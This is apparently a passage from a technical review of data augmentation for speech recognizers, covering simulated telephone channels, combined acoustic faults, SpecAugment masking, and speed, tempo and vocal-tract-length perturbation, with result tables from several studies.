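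The comparison may understate the benefit for a developer with no telephone speech to train on, because even the model without augmentation had trained on 2.1 hours of real landline conversations, out of 47 hours in total. The conversations were also difficult for reasons unrelated to the line. When Zolkepli let the augmented model read each word before marking where it began, the error on real calls fell from 23.2 to 18.4 milliseconds.

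The simulated channels also differed from real ones. Zolkepli compared them with 58 recorded calls from a call center. The real recordings had substantial energy down to about 94 hertz, while the simulation, with its textbook cutoff at 300 hertz, had little below 250 hertz. A more elaborate simulator came closer, reaching down to 156 hertz.

Sending a quarter of the clips through a simulated channel worked about as well as sending half. When Zolkepli sent all of them, results on telephone speech did not improve further, and the error on clean read sentences rose from 10.5 to 11.0 milliseconds.

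### Amharic customer calls

Marilign and colleagues studied how well recognizers transcribe customer-service calls in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. They examined real calls to the operator Ethio Telecom but could not publish them, because callers mention names, account details and payments. Instead, eight people recorded 30.6 hours of scripted customer dialogues on smartphones in a studio. The researchers then passed these recordings through simulated conditions, including the following telephone channels:

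- The "wideband" channel keeps 200 to 3,500 hertz, evens out loud and quiet passages, and adds faint noise and hum. Despite its name, its upper limit is barely above that of a traditional line.
- The 2G channel keeps only 400 to 2,500 hertz. It adds distortion, heavy noise and one to three gaps of 50 to 200 milliseconds.
- The randomized channels draw new settings for each utterance, to keep a model from adapting to one fixed channel. The severe version has up to five gaps, each lasting up to 400 milliseconds.

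None of these channels includes a real speech codec, although Marilign and colleagues had identified low-bitrate codecs as a problem in the real calls.

The recognizer with the lowest average word error rate (WER), Ethio-ASR-Amharic, had a WER of 40.6% on the clean studio recordings, 49.3% on the wideband channel, 50.7% on a randomized channel and 79.4% on the 2G channel. Accuracy on clean speech was a poor predictor of accuracy on these channels. A much larger multilingual model, OmniASR-LLM-7B, had a WER of 31.6% on the studio recordings but 84.3% on the wideband channel.

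Marilign and colleagues then trained Ethio-ASR-Amharic further with a larger, 1,115-hour speech collection, with simulated channels, or with both. The larger collection alone worked better than simulated channels alone. The best version combined the larger collection with simulated channels on 10% of the utterances, and did better on the degraded recordings than a version that applied them to 40%. It reduced WER on the 2G channel from 79.4% to 60.7%, but this improvement includes the effect of the additional speech. WER rose from 23.2% to 25.8% on read speech resembling the original training data.

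Marilign and colleagues measured these gains only on simulated channels. Those channels came from the same set of simulations as the training augmentation, which favors the augmented models. They report no error rates on real calls, so it is unclear how much the training would help an Ethio Telecom customer.

### Several faults at once

A caller in an echoing stairwell may also have a cheap phone and a bad connection. Xie and colleagues created 2.4 million training clips to prepare a recognizer for such combinations. They simulated seven faults: noise, distance from the microphone, an obstruction such as a door, strong echo, rerecording, electronic distortion and dropouts. Distance, obstruction and strong echo describe different paths from the mouth to the microphone, so each clip has at most one of them, along with any number of the other four faults. This allows 63 combinations, of which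 they used 54.

A single number m, drawn between 0 and 1, sets the severity of every fault in a clip. If a setting ranges from a to b and larger values make recognition harder, its value is

θ = a + (b − a) · m

If smaller values are harder, the value is b − (b − a) · m. Suppose a clip simulates distance and dropouts, with m = 0.8. The chance that a dropout begins at a given moment ranges from 0.05 to 0.3, so it is set to 0.05 + 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.25. The cutoff of the filter for distant speech ranges from 3,500 to 4,500 hertz, and lower cutoffs are harder, so the cutoff is set to 4,500 − 1,000 · 0.8 = 3,700 hertz.

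Xie and colleagues chose a shared severity to avoid what they considered inconsistent mixtures, such as strong echo with almost no noise. But real faults can vary independently. An empty church has strong echo and little noise, and someone in a quiet room can have a bad connection.

The program keeps the steps within each fault in a fixed order. When two faults share an operation other than added noise, it keeps only the first fault's version. For example, if distance comes before rerecording, the published procedure keeps the distance filter and drops both rerecording filters, so low frequencies that the second phone would have removed remain. Xie and colleagues did not report how other orders would affect accuracy.

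They discarded any clip with a WER above 70%, which removes many clips in which the words may be inaudible. They used the remaining clips to train Qwen3-ASR, a recognizer from Alibaba. Training began with easier clips and ended with reinforcement learning, in which the model produced several transcripts of each clip and received higher rewards for better ones.

The resulting model, Mega-ASR, reduced average WER from 8.9% to 7.4% on VOiCES, a collection of speech played through loudspeakers and recorded in four real rooms. In the hardest condition, a distant microphone in the fourth room with other voices in the background, WER fell from 54.0% to 45.7%. On NOIZEUS, a set of clean sentences with noise mixed in, average WER fell from 9.5% to 7.5%. The NOIZEUS result is weaker evidence because the researchers had used part of that test to decide how often to simulate severe faults.

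They also collected 1,500 real recordings of the seven faults and their combinations from the internet and 16 participants, and simulated another 3,500. Each cell in the table gives WER before and after the additional training.

| Fault | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 7.5% → 6.3% | 9.5% → 8.3% |
| Distance | 2.2% → 2.4% | 1.5% → 1.6% |
| Obstruction | 1.7% → 1.6% | 1.3% → 1.2% |
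| Strong echo | 10.4% → 8.6% | 14.6% → 12.6% |
| Rerecording | 9.6% → 7.7% | 19.4% → 14.2% |
| Electronic distortion | 1.5% → 1.7% | 3.4% → 3.7% |
| Dropouts | 4.2% → 2.6% | 4.2% → 2.6% |
| Several faults | 3.3% → 2.7% | 5.4% → 4.6% |

For most faults, WER improved by similar amounts on real and simulated recordings. On dropouts, it fell by a relative 38% on both. On combinations of several faults, it fell by 17% on real recordings and 15% on simulated ones. Xie and colleagues claim a reduction of over 30% on complex combinations, but that is compared with other recognizers, not with the model they started from. Results for distance and electronic distortion did not improve, although the original model already made few errors on them.

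Only part of the improvement came from the simulated data. Ordinary training on the same clips reduced WER on VOiCES from 8.9% to 8.3%. Reaching 7.4% also required the gradual increase in difficulty and the reinforcement learning. The researchers did not train a comparison model on clean versions of the clips, so even the first reduction may be partly due to additional training.

Mega-ASR had a higher WER than the original model on some ordinary speech, rising from 6.3% to 7.4% on European Parliament speeches and from 7.6% to 8.2% on English recordings from Common Voice. Xie and colleagues then added a small classifier that sends clean audio to the original model and degraded audio to the new one. This returned WER on both collections to its original level and kept the improvement on VOiCES.

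### Whether synthetic tests predict real performance

In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) compared how recognizers handle synthetic changes and real background noise. They altered English, Italian and German recordings from Common Voice with white noise and changes in pitch and speed, and also mixed in noise recorded in offices, cafés and traffic. Larger models were generally more robust but still had trouble with changes to timing and frequency, and the pattern of errors varied with the model and the language. This variation is a reason not to use one synthetic test as a general measure of robustness. The background noise was real but was mixed in afterward, so these recordings lack the Lombard effect.

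The recordings of Xie and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, in which simulated tests matched real results better for combined faults than for noise alone. Among the seven existing recognizers they tested, the two most accurate on simulated combinations of faults were also the two most accurate on real ones, and the least accurate was the same in both. For noise alone, GPT-4o's transcription model had a WER of 45.8% on simulated noise and 13.2% on real noise, while Kimi-Audio had 14.6% and 35.1%. A developer who chose between these two using the simulated test would have picked the one that did much worse on real recordings.

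## Masking parts of the spectrogram (SpecAugment)

Simulated noise, echo and telephone lines imitate distortions found in real speech. The most widely used augmentation for speech recognizers is a cruder method that blanks out random strips of the log-mel spectrogram during training, while still requiring the recognizer to produce the whole transcript. Park, Chan and colleagues at Google introduced it in *SpecAugment* (2019). It requires no noise recordings, no room simulator and very little computation.

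### The three operations

The method treats the spectrogram as an image whose columns, 10 milliseconds apart, are called frames and whose rows are called frequency channels. The program applies three operations:

1. Time warping, with parameter W. Pick a random frame at least W frames from either end, and move it left or right by a random distance of up to W frames. The speech on one side stretches, the speech on the other side shrinks, and the two ends stay in place.
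2. Frequency masking, with parameter F. Draw a width between 0 and F, pick a random starting channel, and blank that many neighboring channels for the whole utterance.
3. Time masking, with parameter T. Draw a width between 0 and T, pick a random starting frame, and blank that many consecutive frames in every channel. Another parameter, p, limits the width to a fraction of the utterance.

If warping moves frame 400 to position 440, for example, frame 200 moves to 220, and the first four seconds of speech last 10% longer. Blanking a cell means setting it to zero. Since Park and colleagues first normalize each spectrogram to a mean of zero, a blanked cell has the spectrogram's average value, not the value for silence.

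A policy sets the parameters and the number of masks. The "LibriSpeech double" policy uses W = 80, F = 27 and T = 100, with two frequency masks and two time masks. In a 10-second utterance with 1,000 frames and 80 channels, a time mask is 50 frames wide on average, so two cover 100 frames, or 10% of the utterance. A frequency mask is 13.5 channels wide on average, so two cover 27 channels, or 34%. These figures ignore overlap between masks. The policy can hide at most 20% of the frames and 68% of the channels.

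On a two-second command, the same two time masks would cover half of the frames on average, and on a 30-second recording they would cover only 3%. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets*, therefore proposed an adaptive policy. For an utterance of τ frames, it sets

number of time masks = min(20, ⌊0.04 · τ⌋)

T = ⌊0.04 · τ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The two-second command gets 8 masks averaging 4 frames each, which cover 16% of it before overlap. The 10-second utterance gets 20 masks averaging 20 frames, which cover 40%. The adaptive policy reduced word error rate (WER) on LibriSpeech's harder test set, called test-other, from 6.8% to 6.0%. But it also hides about four times as much of a typical 10-second utterance as the double policy does, so the improvement may come from heavier masking and not from fitting the masks to the length. On Google's own,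 more varied data, Park and colleagues found no adaptive policy that did better than a fixed one.

### From overfitting to underfitting

The first experiments used Listen, Attend and Spell (LAS) recognizers trained on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of audiobooks. The table gives WER on test-other without a separate language model. The first number in each network's name is the number of layers that process the sound, and the second is their width. The double schedule trains for twice as long as the basic one.

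| Network and training schedule | No augmentation | LibriSpeech double policy |
|---|---|---|
| LAS-4-1024, basic | 13.4% | 9.2% |
| LAS-4-1024, double | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| LAS-6-1024, double | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| LAS-6-1280, double | 12.9% | 7.7% |

For the largest network, masking reduced WER by 40%, from 12.9% to 7.7%. Longer training and a larger network lowered WER by 1.5 points with masking but only 0.5 points without it. Park and colleagues explain that masking changes the problem from overfitting to underfitting. Without augmentation, a large network learns its training examples in too much detail and does much worse on new ones. With masking, the networks did not fully learn even the unmasked training set. A bigger network and more training can usually fix underfitting, and about 24 days of training brought the largest network's WER down to 6.8%.

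The masks matter much more than the warping. In tests on the smallest network with one mask of each kind, WER was 10.0% with all three operations, 10.1% without warping, 10.9% without time masking and 11.0% without frequency masking. Warping is also the slowest of the three, so Park and colleagues recommend dropping it first. The speech toolkit WeNet leaves it out by default, according to *A Policy-based Approach to the SpecAugment Method for Low Resource E2E ASR* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2022).

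These results provide little evidence about natural shift, because test-other consists of audiobooks, like the training data. A second experiment, with models trained on 300 hours of Switchboard telephone conversations, provides slightly more. Masking reduced WER from 11.2% to 8.5% on Switchboard test calls and from 21.6% to 16.1% on CallHome, a different collection of calls. The relative reductions were almost the same, at 24% and 25%.

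### Masking compared with multi-condition training

Park and colleagues then compared masking with multi-condition training, the simulated noise and reverberation that Google was already using. They trained a streaming recognizer, which transcribes speech as it arrives, on a large set of speech from several domains. They simulated the noise and reverberation with the room simulator developed for Google Home. Their masking policy used two frequency masks and two time masks of up to half a second each, with no warping. Long blank stretches made training this network unstable, so they filled the time masks with random noise.

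The test sets were voice searches, the same searches with simulated noise, audiobooks read by a speech synthesizer, telephone speech and YouTube videos. The table gives WER.

| Training speech | Search | Search with simulated noise | Synthesized audiobooks | Telephone | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.7% | 14.3% | 4.5% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Multi-condition | 6.6% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
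| Clean, frequency masks only | 6.4% | 13.4% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| Clean, masked | 6.2% | 12.9% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Multi-condition, masked | 6.9% | 9.7% | 4.5% | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| 80% masked clean, 20% multi-condition | 6.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

On all four test sets without added noise, training on masked clean speech gave lower error rates than multi-condition training, including on telephone speech (7.2% against 7.8%) and YouTube (10.3% against 11.8%). On YouTube, multi-condition training did worse than no augmentation. Park and colleagues call all four sets natural, although one uses a synthetic voice.

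Masking did clearly worse than multi-condition training on simulated noise, with a WER of 12.9% against 9.6%. That test favors multi-condition training, because the same simulator produced the training and test noise. There is still good reason to expect a difference, because masking only removes sound, so it doesn't train the recognizer to ignore added sound, such as a television, that it may mistake for speech.

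The mixture in the last row beat multi-condition training on all five sets, even on simulated noise, although only a fifth of its training speech was noisy. Compared with masked clean speech alone, it was 0.1 points worse on searches and YouTube and 3.5 points better in noise.

Masking the noisy speech itself worked less well. Park and colleagues write that it gave worse results than multi-condition training on every test set, but their table shows this for only three. WER fell from 11.8% to 10.8% on YouTube and from 4.6% to 4.5% on audiobooks. The losses may occur because noise and masks together hide too much of some words, though the study did not test this.

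The comparison is limited as evidence about natural shift because the training data covered several domains, which may have included telephone speech and YouTube audio.

### Speech from a domain absent from training

Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues (2020), in *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio*, tested masking under a more definite shift. They trained a streaming recognizer on short Google searches, again with simulated noise, and tested it on other material. Masking reduced WER as follows:

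- on searches, from 4.9% to 4.6%
- on synthesized audiobook passages, from 48.6% to 16.5%
- on YouTube videos, from 67.0% to 52.9%

The relative reduction was 6% in the training domain, 66% on audiobooks and 21% on YouTube. Here, adding masking to multi-condition training helped, including on searches, where the larger Google study had found a small loss.

Much of the original error came from the length of the recordings rather than their sound. Half of the training searches lasted under 5 seconds, while the typical audiobook passage lasted about a minute. On long recordings, recognizers of this type can start to output nothing. To separate the two causes, Chiu and colleagues trained another model on short YouTube clips and tested it on call-center conversations. Masking reduced its WER from 27.6% to 21.5%. Cutting the calls into overlapping 16-second pieces before recognition, without masking,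 reduced it to 22.4%. Doing both reduced it to 20.3%. After accounting for recording length, masking therefore improved WER on the unfamiliar domain by about 2 points instead of 6.

A recognizer trained only on LibriSpeech had a WER of 99.8% on YouTube videos because it left out nearly every word. It failed from early in training, and Chiu and colleagues concluded that masking and similar training measures would not fix the problem as well as cutting the videos into shorter pieces. Cutting them reduced WER to 33.0%, and many of the remaining errors were words that sounded like the correct ones.

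### Why hiding sound helps

Researchers give three explanations for why masking works, and they disagree about which matters most. The first is that masking is a form of regularization, meaning it keeps the recognizer from memorizing its training examples. The second is that masking forces the recognizer to work out hidden sounds from context. The third is that real recordings also have missing parts, and masking trains the recognizer to handle them.

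Regularization is consistent with the change from overfitting to underfitting and with what Chiu and colleagues saw during training. With more training, their search recognizer improved on searches but got worse on audiobooks. They traced this to the encoder, the part of the network that processes sound. When they stopped training the encoder early and continued training only the part that predicts the next piece of text, WER on audiobooks was 14.0%, compared with 45.1% when everything kept training. Adding random noise to the network's weights, which hides no sound, reduced WER on audiobooks from 48.6% to 31.3%. Some of the benefit of masking under natural shift must therefore be available without hiding sound.

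Regularization alone doesn't explain why masks should be solid strips, since dropout, an older form of regularization, switches off scattered parts of a network at random. Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* that neighboring frames are very similar, so a recognizer can easily fill in one missing frame. A wide gap forces it to use more distant frames. The researchers doubled the maximum width of time masks and used fewer of them to keep the hidden share the same. WER on telephone speech fell from 13.2% to 12.8% for a recognizer that learns its own features from the raw sound wave, and stayed at 12.8% for one using a log-mel spectrogram.

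Yao, Kang and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence for context in *CR-CTC*. They gave the recognizer two copies of each utterance with different masks, and penalized it whenever its outputs for the two differed. Where one copy has a gap, the other usually has the sound, so the penalty teaches the recognizer to guess what belongs in the gap. They also masked 2.5 times as much time as usual. WER on test-other fell from 6.0% to 4.6%. Without the extra time masking it was 5.0%, and extra frequency masking instead gave no improvement. When they dropped the penalty for masked frames, WER rose to 5.3%. But heavier time masking without the penalty raised the ordinary recognizer's WER from 6.0% to 6.3%. A recognizer evidently can learn from context this way, but ordinary masking may not teach it much.

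In *Error Rate is Not Enough*, Ibaraki and Chiang (2026) examined how masking affects the recognition of individual speech sounds. They trained recognizers for four languages, each with less than five hours of transcribed speech. Masking reduced WER in all four, by about 2 points on average, and reduced confusions between vowels and consonants by 18%. Errors in tone, where pitch distinguishes words, rose by 4% in the one tonal language. Errors in palatalization, which involves raising the tongue during a consonant, rose by 7%. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own.

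Their explanation is that vowels and consonants differ in several ways at once, such as length and the overall shape of the spectrum, so a recognizer can learn to use one cue when a mask hides another. Tone depends almost entirely on pitch, so the recognizer has no second cue to use. Tone and palatalization were also the rarest categories in the training speech, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of rarity from the effect of lacking a second cue. Tone errors did not grow steadily as Ibaraki and Chiang lengthened the masks from 60 to 200 milliseconds, so mask length was not the cause.

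The third explanation was part of the original motivation, because Park and colleagues wanted features that are robust to a partial loss of frequencies and of short stretches of speech. *Masked Autoencoders as Universal Speech Enhancer* (2026) uses time masks to imitate lost packets and high-frequency masks to imitate a low sampling rate.

In *Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2025) object to masking because people do not produce partial sounds. They argue that it mainly trains the recognizer to guess missing words, which adds variety in language but not in voices. They also suggest that the reported gains from masking come partly from test sets that resemble the training data.

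The results on telephone speech count against this. A telephone line transmits only part of each sound a speaker produces. In Google's large study, frequency masks alone reduced telephone WER from 10.3% to 8.0%, most of the reduction that the full policy achieved. The same masks did not help on YouTube, where WER went from 11.3% to 11.4%. We would expect this pattern if frequency masks prepare a recognizer for missing frequencies.

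On YouTube, only the full policy helped, reducing WER to 10.3%. Videos rarely have half-second gaps, so regularization or context is a more likely cause than training with missing sound. Resemblance between training and test data also cannot explain why Chiu and colleagues' search recognizer improved more on YouTube than on searches. The objection is more convincing for voices, because a mask cannot turn an adult's voice into a child's or supply an unfamiliar accent. However, masking reduced WER on accented speech from 56.6% to 46.1% in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

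### Variants and current use

Several variants choose the masks less randomly. *Effective Decoder Masking for Transformer Based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) describes semantic masking, which hides the frames of whole words so that the recognizer must infer the words from the rest of the sentence. This requires knowing where each word begins and ends. SpecSub replaces a stretch of the spectrogram with an earlier one instead of blanking it.

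Other variants adjust the strength of masking during training. Li and colleagues measured how much each operation hurt the recognizer on held-out speech and applied the more harmful ones more often. When trained on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, the recognizer had a WER on test-other of 32.7% without augmentation, 23.2% with standard masking and 21.5% with their method. Lu and Li (2024), in *Sample-Adaptive Data Augmentation with Progressive Scheduling*, masked easy utterances more heavily than hard ones and reduced WER from 23.3% to 21.5%, but they had to start with a recognizer already partly trained with standard masking. When they trained from scratch, their method reached only 23.1%. Both studies tested on audiobooks, so neither shows better performance under natural shift.

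In *Wav2Aug*, Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli (2026) still describe SpecAugment as the dominant augmentation for speech. Their alternative alters the sound wave directly, applying two operations at a time from a set that includes added noise, missing frequencies, gaps, speed changes and clipping. On five recognition tests it came close to SpecAugment but did not beat it overall. In the same tests, masking with the original LibriSpeech settings reduced WER from 11.4% to 7.3% for a recognizer trained from scratch on 1,000 hours of German. The best masking policy reduced WER only from 20.4% to 19.1% for a version of Whisper trained further on 54 hours of Arabic. The languages and amounts of data differ, but it is plausible that masking helps less when a model has already been trained on a huge and varied dataset.

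Radford and colleagues also used masking when they trained Whisper's Large V2 model, with one time mask and one frequency mask. They trained that model for longer and added two other forms of regularization as well, so the effect of the masks alone is unknown. Models such as wav2vec 2.0 take in the raw sound wave and have no spectrogram to mask, so developers instead mask parts of the network's internal representation of the sound.

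Recent recognizers often use more masking than the original policies. *BranchShine-CR* (2026), which transcribes many languages in phonetic symbols, uses the two-copy method of Yao and colleagues, with up to 25 time masks covering as much as 37.5% of each copy. Too much masking can increase errors, however. *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What* (2026) trains a language model to transcribe conversations and identify the speakers. Hiding about 15% of the input gave the lowest error rates, while hiding about 48% made three of the four measures worse.

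The limit depends on the length of the speech. Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli also trained a classifier on Google Speech Commands, which contains single spoken words lasting about a second. With the LibriSpeech settings, which allow time masks up to a second wide, the error rate rose from 4.1% to 5.1%. A mask that wide can cover the entire word, leaving a labeled example with no speech in it. A policy that limits each time mask to a fifth of the recording reduced the error rate to 3.6%.

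## Changing speed, tempo and vocal tract length

Masking leaves the speaker's voice and pace unchanged in the parts of a recording it doesn't hide. Developers can prepare a recognizer for new speakers by altering the voice. The methods that need the least computation stretch or squeeze a whole recording in time, frequency or both, by the same factor throughout.

### Vocal tract length and the frequency warp

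When someone says a vowel, the vocal folds in the throat vibrate and make a buzz. The rate of vibration is the pitch. The vocal tract, which runs from the vocal folds to the lips, strengthens some frequencies in the buzz and weakens others. Phoneticians call the strengthened frequencies resonances or formants, and listeners tell vowels apart mainly by the lowest two.

A simple model treats the vocal tract as a straight tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips. Its resonances are

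F_n = (2n − 1) · c / (4L)

where L is the length of the tube, c is the speed of sound and n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. A tube 17.5 centimeters long, with sound traveling at 350 meters per second, has resonances at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 hertz. If the tube is 15.9 centimeters long, they rise to 550, 1,650 and 2,750 hertz. Each is 1.1 times higher, because L divides every resonance equally. Stretching the frequency axis of a recording by 1.1 therefore roughly imitates a speaker with a shorter vocal tract.

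Navdeep Jaitly and Geoffrey Hinton turned this into an augmentation in *Vocal Tract Length Perturbation (VTLP) Improves Speech Recognition* (2013). Earlier recognizers had estimated a warp for each speaker to bring all voices closer to an average one. Jaitly and Hinton did the opposite, drawing a random factor α between 0.9 and 1.1 for each training utterance to make the voices more varied. Their warp moves a frequency f to

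G(f) = α · f, for f ≤ F_hi · min(α, 1) / α

Here F_hi is 4,800 hertz, high enough to cover the important resonances. Above the limit, the warp follows another straight line that ends at the highest frequency in the recording, so no sound moves off the top of the spectrogram. With α = 1.1 and a top frequency of 8,000 hertz, 500 hertz moves to 550 and 4,364 hertz moves to 4,800. The warp squeezes everything between 4,364 and 8,000 hertz into the range from 4,800 to 8,000 hertz.

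They tested it on TIMIT, a small collection of read American English sentences, and measured the phone error rate, which is like WER but counts speech sounds instead of words. The error rate fell by an average of 0.65 percentage points for networks of various depths, and by 1 point for a convolutional network. Some of this improvement may come from also averaging the network's outputs over several warps of each test recording. The test speakers were new, but the sentences and recording conditions were like those in training, so the result is evidence about unfamiliar voices, not other kinds of shift.

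Most programs warp the audio by moving the frequency bands of the log-mel spectrogram. In *Improved Vocal Tract Length Perturbation*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2019) instead rebuilt the sound wave from the warped spectrum, which let them add simulated room echo afterward. On LibriSpeech, a wider range of warp factors, from 0.8 to 1.2, worked best.

### Tempo and speed

A tempo change alters only how long the speech lasts. A program cuts the sound wave into short overlapping pieces and moves them closer together or further apart, choosing positions where the waves line up. A speed change, like playing a vinyl record too fast or too slowly, turns the original sound wave x(t) into x(αt), which divides the duration by α and multiplies every frequency by α. The table shows the effect of a factor of 1.1 on a 10-second recording.

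| Change | Duration | Pitch of 120 Hz | Resonance at 500 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 9.1 s | 120 Hz | 500 Hz |
| Vocal tract warp | 10 s | 132 Hz | 550 Hz |
| Speed | 9.1 s | 132 Hz | 550 Hz |

The warp changes pitch as well as resonances because it stretches the whole spectrum. Pitch shifting can also change both. Vieting and colleagues shifted pitch by changing the tempo and then resampling the audio to its original duration, and resampling moves the resonances too.

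Moderate changes to speed, tempo or vocal tract length leave the transcript correct, but changing speed or tempo alters the duration, which makes any word-timing labels wrong. Lowering the speed also leaves the top of the recording's frequency range empty. At a speed factor of 0.9, audio that originally reached 8,000 hertz stops at 7,200.

### Results on telephone calls and other speech

In *Audio Augmentation for Speech Recognition*, Ko, Peddinti and colleagues (2015) compared the three methods on 300 hours of Switchboard telephone conversations. They added copies of the training speech changed by factors of 0.9 and 1.1, which tripled the data, so they trained for a third as many passes to keep the total training time similar. The table gives WER on 20 Switchboard conversations and 20 from CallHome, which has more foreign accents.

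| Training speech | Switchboard | CallHome | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 13.7% | 27.7% | 20.7% |
| With tempo changes | 13.5% | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| With vocal tract warping | 13.1% | 26.5% | 19.9% |
| With speed changes | 13.1% | 26.1% | 19.7% |
| With speed changes, trained three times as long | 12.9% | 25.7% | 19.3% |

Speed changes gave the lowest error overall. In the longest run, they reduced error by a relative 6% on Switchboard and 7% on CallHome, so the benefit was hardly larger on the less familiar CallHome calls. On Mandarin broadcast news, longer training lowered WER only when combined with speed changes. Doubling the training time without augmentation raised WER from 18.5% to 18.6%, while longer training with speed changes lowered it from 18.3% to 18.1%.

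A speed change combines a warp with a change in duration, but this combination does not seem to explain why it worked best. When Ko and colleagues combined vocal tract warping with separate time stretching, WER rose from 19.9% to 20.1%. Using five warping factors instead of three did not help either.

Ko and colleagues also tested speed changes on other collections. WER fell from 17.9% to 17.2% on TED talks and from 12.9% to 12.5% on LibriSpeech, but it barely changed on the far-field speech of ASpIRE, from 30.8% to 30.7%. The ASpIRE training data already included reverberant copies, and they suggest that these had varied the speech enough. If so, speed changes mostly act as general regularization, which another augmentation can replace. However, they did not test speed changes on ASpIRE without the reverberant copies, and its training set of 5,500 hours was also much larger than the others.

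The methods rank differently with newer networks. Vieting and colleagues trained on the same Switchboard collection, with masking in every run. WER was 13.0% with no further augmentation and, after tuning each method, 12.6% with tempo changes, 13.1% with speed changes and 13.2% with pitch shifts. The best tempo factors ranged from 0.7 to 1.3, much wider than the range of Ko and colleagues, so tempo changes may have worked best partly because recognizers tolerate stronger changes of this kind. Larger pitch shifts made results worse.

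These changes often have small effects on models that have already trained on a huge amount of speech. In *Benchmarking Children's ASR with Supervised and Self-supervised Speech Foundation Models*, Fan, Shankar and Alwan (2024) trained the small version of Whisper further on MyST, a set of recordings of American schoolchildren talking with a virtual science tutor. Training on the real recordings alone lowered WER from 13.4% to 9.3%. Adding augmented copies lowered it to 9.0% with warping, 8.9% with speed changes and 8.8% with pitch shifts, and combining any of these with masking did no better. On a separate set of recordings, warping and pitch shifts raised WER slightly, from 8.4% to 8.6%.

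Folkertsma, Tienkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer*, had reason to expect more from warping, because mouth surgery can change the mouth's resonances. They fine-tuned Whisper Large V3 on speech from Dutch patients and tested it on patients left out of training. WER was 19.6% without augmentation, 19.5% with speed changes and 19.8% with warping. The study had only 11 patients, too few to detect a small benefit.

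*Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026) reports a much larger gain, although it does not separate speed changes from added noise. For a small Whisper model on volunteer recordings, WER was 34.4% without the two augmentations and 27.1% with them. Another model without augmentation, trained with a higher learning rate and larger batches, reached 28.6%, so much of the apparent benefit may depend on how well the training settings suit the unaugmented model.

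### Imitating children with adult speech

Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, so their resonances are higher, as is their pitch. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2025) estimated how several factors affected the errors of four recognizers on children's speech. The number of words in the recording and the child's age had the largest effects, while pronunciation and background noise mattered less. The researchers used age to represent physical development, which warping can partly imitate. But age also affects fluency, and warping does nothing about short recordings.

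Speeding up adult speech raises its pitch toward a child's, as *Data Augmentation For Children's Speech Recognition* (2020) points out, but children tend to speak more slowly than adults. *Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models* (2025) imitates children's speech by multiplying the pitch of adult speech by 1.2 and its speaking rate by 0.8, which a single speed factor can't do because it changes both by the same ratio.

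Pitch and resonances need not rise by the same amount either. Thienpondt and Demuynck (2022), in *Transfer Learning for Robust Low-Resource Children's Speech ASR*, therefore warped them separately. They treated the spectrum of speech Y(ω) as a product:

Y(ω) = S(ω) · V(ω)

S(ω) is the buzz of the vocal folds at frequency ω, and V(ω) is the effect of the vocal tract. Their program follows these steps:

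1. Smooth the spectrum to estimate V, and divide Y by V to get S.
2. Stretch S and V by two separate random factors, each between 1 and 1.3.
3. Multiply the results and turn the new spectrum back into sound.

They started with a model pretrained on adult speech in many languages. They then trained it on 7.4 hours of British children's speech and 15.5 hours of adult speech, which they altered in different ways. The table gives WER on children aged 4 to 14.

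| Change to the adult speech | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8% |
| Turned into a spectrum and back, without warping | 6.3% |
| One warp for pitch and resonances | 5.6% |
| Separate warps for pitch and resonances | 4.9% |

Warping accounted for most of the total improvement, but about a quarter came from turning the speech into a spectrum and back, which leaves faint distortions. Separate warps helped the youngest children most. Every model in the table also trained on real children's speech from the same collection, so these results do not show that warped adult speech can replace it. A model trained only on unaltered adult speech had a WER of 18.6%, and Thienpondt and Demuynck did not report how much warping would improve that model.

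Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* that children also hesitate more and pronounce sounds less precisely than adults. Stretching adult speech doesn't add these traits, which are present in real recordings of children. Training on 9.5 hours of such recordings reduced the small Whisper model's WER on children's stories from 19.8% to 8.8%.

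### Accents and children's speech after training on audiobooks

Liu and colleagues, who object that masking adds no variety in voices, designed an augmentation to supply that variety. They used the architecture of Whisper's Base model but trained it from scratch on LibriSpeech's 960 hours, all read by adults. The augmentation makes three kinds of change:

- It shifts the pitch of many recordings. The largest upward shifts imitate children and some downward shifts imitate older people.
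- It multiplies the loudness by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5.
- It finds the louder columns of the spectrogram, which it treats as vowels. Within each vowel it repeats or removes columns, shuffles them, and multiplies their intensity by a factor between 0.5 and 2.

The vowel changes are meant to imitate differences in duration and accent. The table shows WER on LibriSpeech's harder test set and on three datasets not used in training. L2-Arctic contains English read by non-native speakers, and ENNI contains stories told by young children. Training hours include repeated passes over the data, so 20,000 hours is about 21 passes through LibriSpeech.

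| Augmentation and training hours | LibriSpeech test-other | L2-Arctic | MyST | ENNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 20,000 | 29.0% | 56.6% | 77.3% | 90.4% |
| Masking, 20,000 | 24.4% | 46.1% | 65.0% | 92.3% |
| SpecMix, 20,000 | 22.3% | 44.1% | 67.5% | 85.3% |
| Voice changes, 20,000 | 25.0% | 44.9% | 63.1% | 82.4% |
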